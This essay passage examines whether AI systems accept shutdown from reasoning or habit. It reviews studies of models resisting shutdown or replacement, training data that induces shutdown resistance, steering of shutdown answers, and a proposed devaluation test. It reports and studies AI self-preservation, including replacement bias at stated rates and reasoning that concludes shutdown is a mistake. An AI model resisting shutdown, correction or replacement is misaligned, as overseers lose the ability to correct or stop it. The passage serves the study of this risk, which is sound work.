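Explanations do seem to help in more realistic training. Anthropic reports on its research blog that examples of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. Training on situations close to a particular test improved results on that test, but not on other measures of misalignment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples of good behaviour could then end up with different values, depending on the documents.

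Later training can also undo earlier training. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on harmless material could erase a safety-related behaviour while leaving a model's abilities intact. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training data with unexpected effects and found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the effects of 64 datasets, choosing between two options for each, were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because Ye and colleagues were looking for such datasets, the total doesn't measure how often these effects occur by accident. But the prediction results show that reading the training data is not a reliable way to rule them out.

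Researchers can also try to change a model's answers without retraining the model. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, adjusted a very small model's internal activity as it chose between accepting a shutdown and continuing. In 96 new shutdown scenarios, the method changed the answer to acceptance in only two, and in each of those only when the two options appeared in one particular order. The model was choosing between the letters A and B, with no real process to stop, and Davaripour warns against reading any motive into its choices.

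### A devaluation test for shutdown

A devaluation test would remove the purpose of a shutdown and check whether the system still accepted it. For example, engineers might tell a hospital's scheduling system that they will switch it off tonight because it has been double-booking operating theatres. In one version of the test, the system is then told that the fault was in a different program, so switching it off would fix nothing. In another, the facts stay the same but the wording changes from "shut down" to "retire" or "take offline". The three sources of acceptance predict different results.

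| Source of acceptance | The shutdown would no longer fix anything | Only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about what the shutdown achieves | Acceptance weakens | No change |
| Preferences that ignore shutdown | No change | No change |
| A habit tied to familiar phrases | No change | Acceptance may fail |

An AI's acceptance of shutdown could weaken without the AI resisting. A well-designed system might point out that the fault is elsewhere, ask whether the engineers still want to go ahead, and then let them shut it down. Researchers would therefore need to record the system's objections and questions as well as whether it complied.

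The test is harder to run on a language model than on a rat. Adams and Dickinson could put the rats off their food by making them ill, but a language model usually learns from text that a shutdown has lost its purpose. Changing the purpose therefore also changes the wording. Researchers would need many paraphrases of the same facts, and pairs of messages in which one small word, such as "not", reverses the facts.

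The purpose of accepting shutdown is also unclear. If a system accepts shutdown to keep people in control, that purpose remains even when the fault turns out to be elsewhere. It would no longer apply if, for example, the request came from a thief. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test that inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents, partly addresses this by letting an agent check whether a request is valid. The researchers also analyse the reasons agents give for not complying, such as prioritising their task. But given the replacement scenarios, those reasons may not be what caused the choice.

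No published study seems to have run the whole test, but several have run parts of it. In Migliarini's experiment, the bias against replacement shrank as the new system's advantage grew, so the models were responding to how much the change would achieve. Yet the bias persisted when the old system was a known security risk, at rates of 31 to 78 percent across the six models tested.

Wording also affected the results. An instruction to accept replacement reduced one non-reasoning model's rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent, and describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system reduced it to 67.9 percent. The second reduction is hard to interpret, because a fine-tuned version may really preserve more of the old system. Thorstad describes a follow-up to one of the shutdown tests in which three leading models stopped resisting when researchers told them the reason for the shutdown.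 Clearer instructions worked just as well, so the models may only have needed to understand what they were supposed to do.

The closest thing to a devaluation result comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest bias. When Migliarini and colleagues gave it the published test scores of real competitors, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any of them, including some that scored lower than it did. Its agreement rate ranged from 51 to 100 percent, depending on the competitor. If the purpose of replacement is to get a better system, the model kept agreeing even when replacement didn't serve that purpose, as it would out of habit. But it may have been leaving the choice to the people in charge, which could serve a different goal, and the variation in its agreement rate suggests that it was not ignoring the differences between competitors.

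These results suggest that what current models say about shutdown depends on both the facts and the framing, to a degree that varies by model. They are not enough to classify any model's acceptance of shutdown as reasoning or habit. Most of them also come from written recommendations, which may be as poor a guide to behaviour as people's answers to trolley problems.

### Whether reasoning or habit would be safer

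People may prefer an AI that understands why it should accept shutdown, because understanding should carry over to situations its training never covered, while a habit might not. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training perfectly. In a new situation with enough other options, most of these goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that real models learn general concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. He is probably right that the theorem is too pessimistic about current models, but the model that learned to box only its maths answers shows that training can generalise much less than its designers want.

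Reasoning is also risky, because it can lead a system to conclude that shutdown is a mistake. The overconfident robot in the off-switch game and Mao's archive system both reach this conclusion without any desire to live. If a system accepts shutdown only when shutdown serves a purpose, a person could also persuade it that the purpose no longer applies. A habit is harder to change by argument, as long as the system does not start reasoning about whether to follow it.

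Anthropic's policy is meant to combine the benefits of reasoning and habit, much like a first-aider's if-then plan. A system could accept, for good reasons, that it should not reconsider whether to comply each time someone wants to switch it off. The policy also shares the plan's weakness, since the system might accept a shutdown that served no purpose. That may be acceptable as long as unnecessary shutdowns are much less harmful than a dangerous system that stays on.

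### How shutdown differs from a rescue

Human rescuers act against an evolved drive to survive, and an AI need not have one. If it doesn't, accepting shutdown takes no courage, and there is no such drive for training or reasoning to overcome. Mao suggests that current models probably learned their self-preserving behaviour from human writing. If so, training might remove it more easily than a person's fear of death, but further training might also bring the behaviour back.

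Rescuers also usually hope to live, as even Beltrame may have. For a system that accepts shutdown, being switched off is the intended result rather than a risk. In that respect, accepting shutdown is closer to self-sacrifice than to most rescues that earn a Carnegie Medal. But the system usually only has to leave the switch alone, while a rescuer has to run towards danger. A better comparison is a ship's officer who stays aboard because he was ordered to.

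A system's loss in being shut down is much less clear than a person's loss in dying. Engineers can often restart a system from the same stored files, and other copies may be running at the same time. Erasing every copy would be different, and so might retraining that changed the system's values. It is also uncertain whether a system is someone who can be harmed. Anthropic says that Claude's moral status is "deeply uncertain", and Mao leaves open whether indifference to continuing would be bad for a system that had an inner life.

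Whether an AI system accepts shutdown through reasoning or habit matters less when the shutdown can be reversed. A rescuer who runs into an empty burning house out of habit may die for nothing, but if an AI system accepts a pointless shutdown out of habit, its operators can usually switch it back on.
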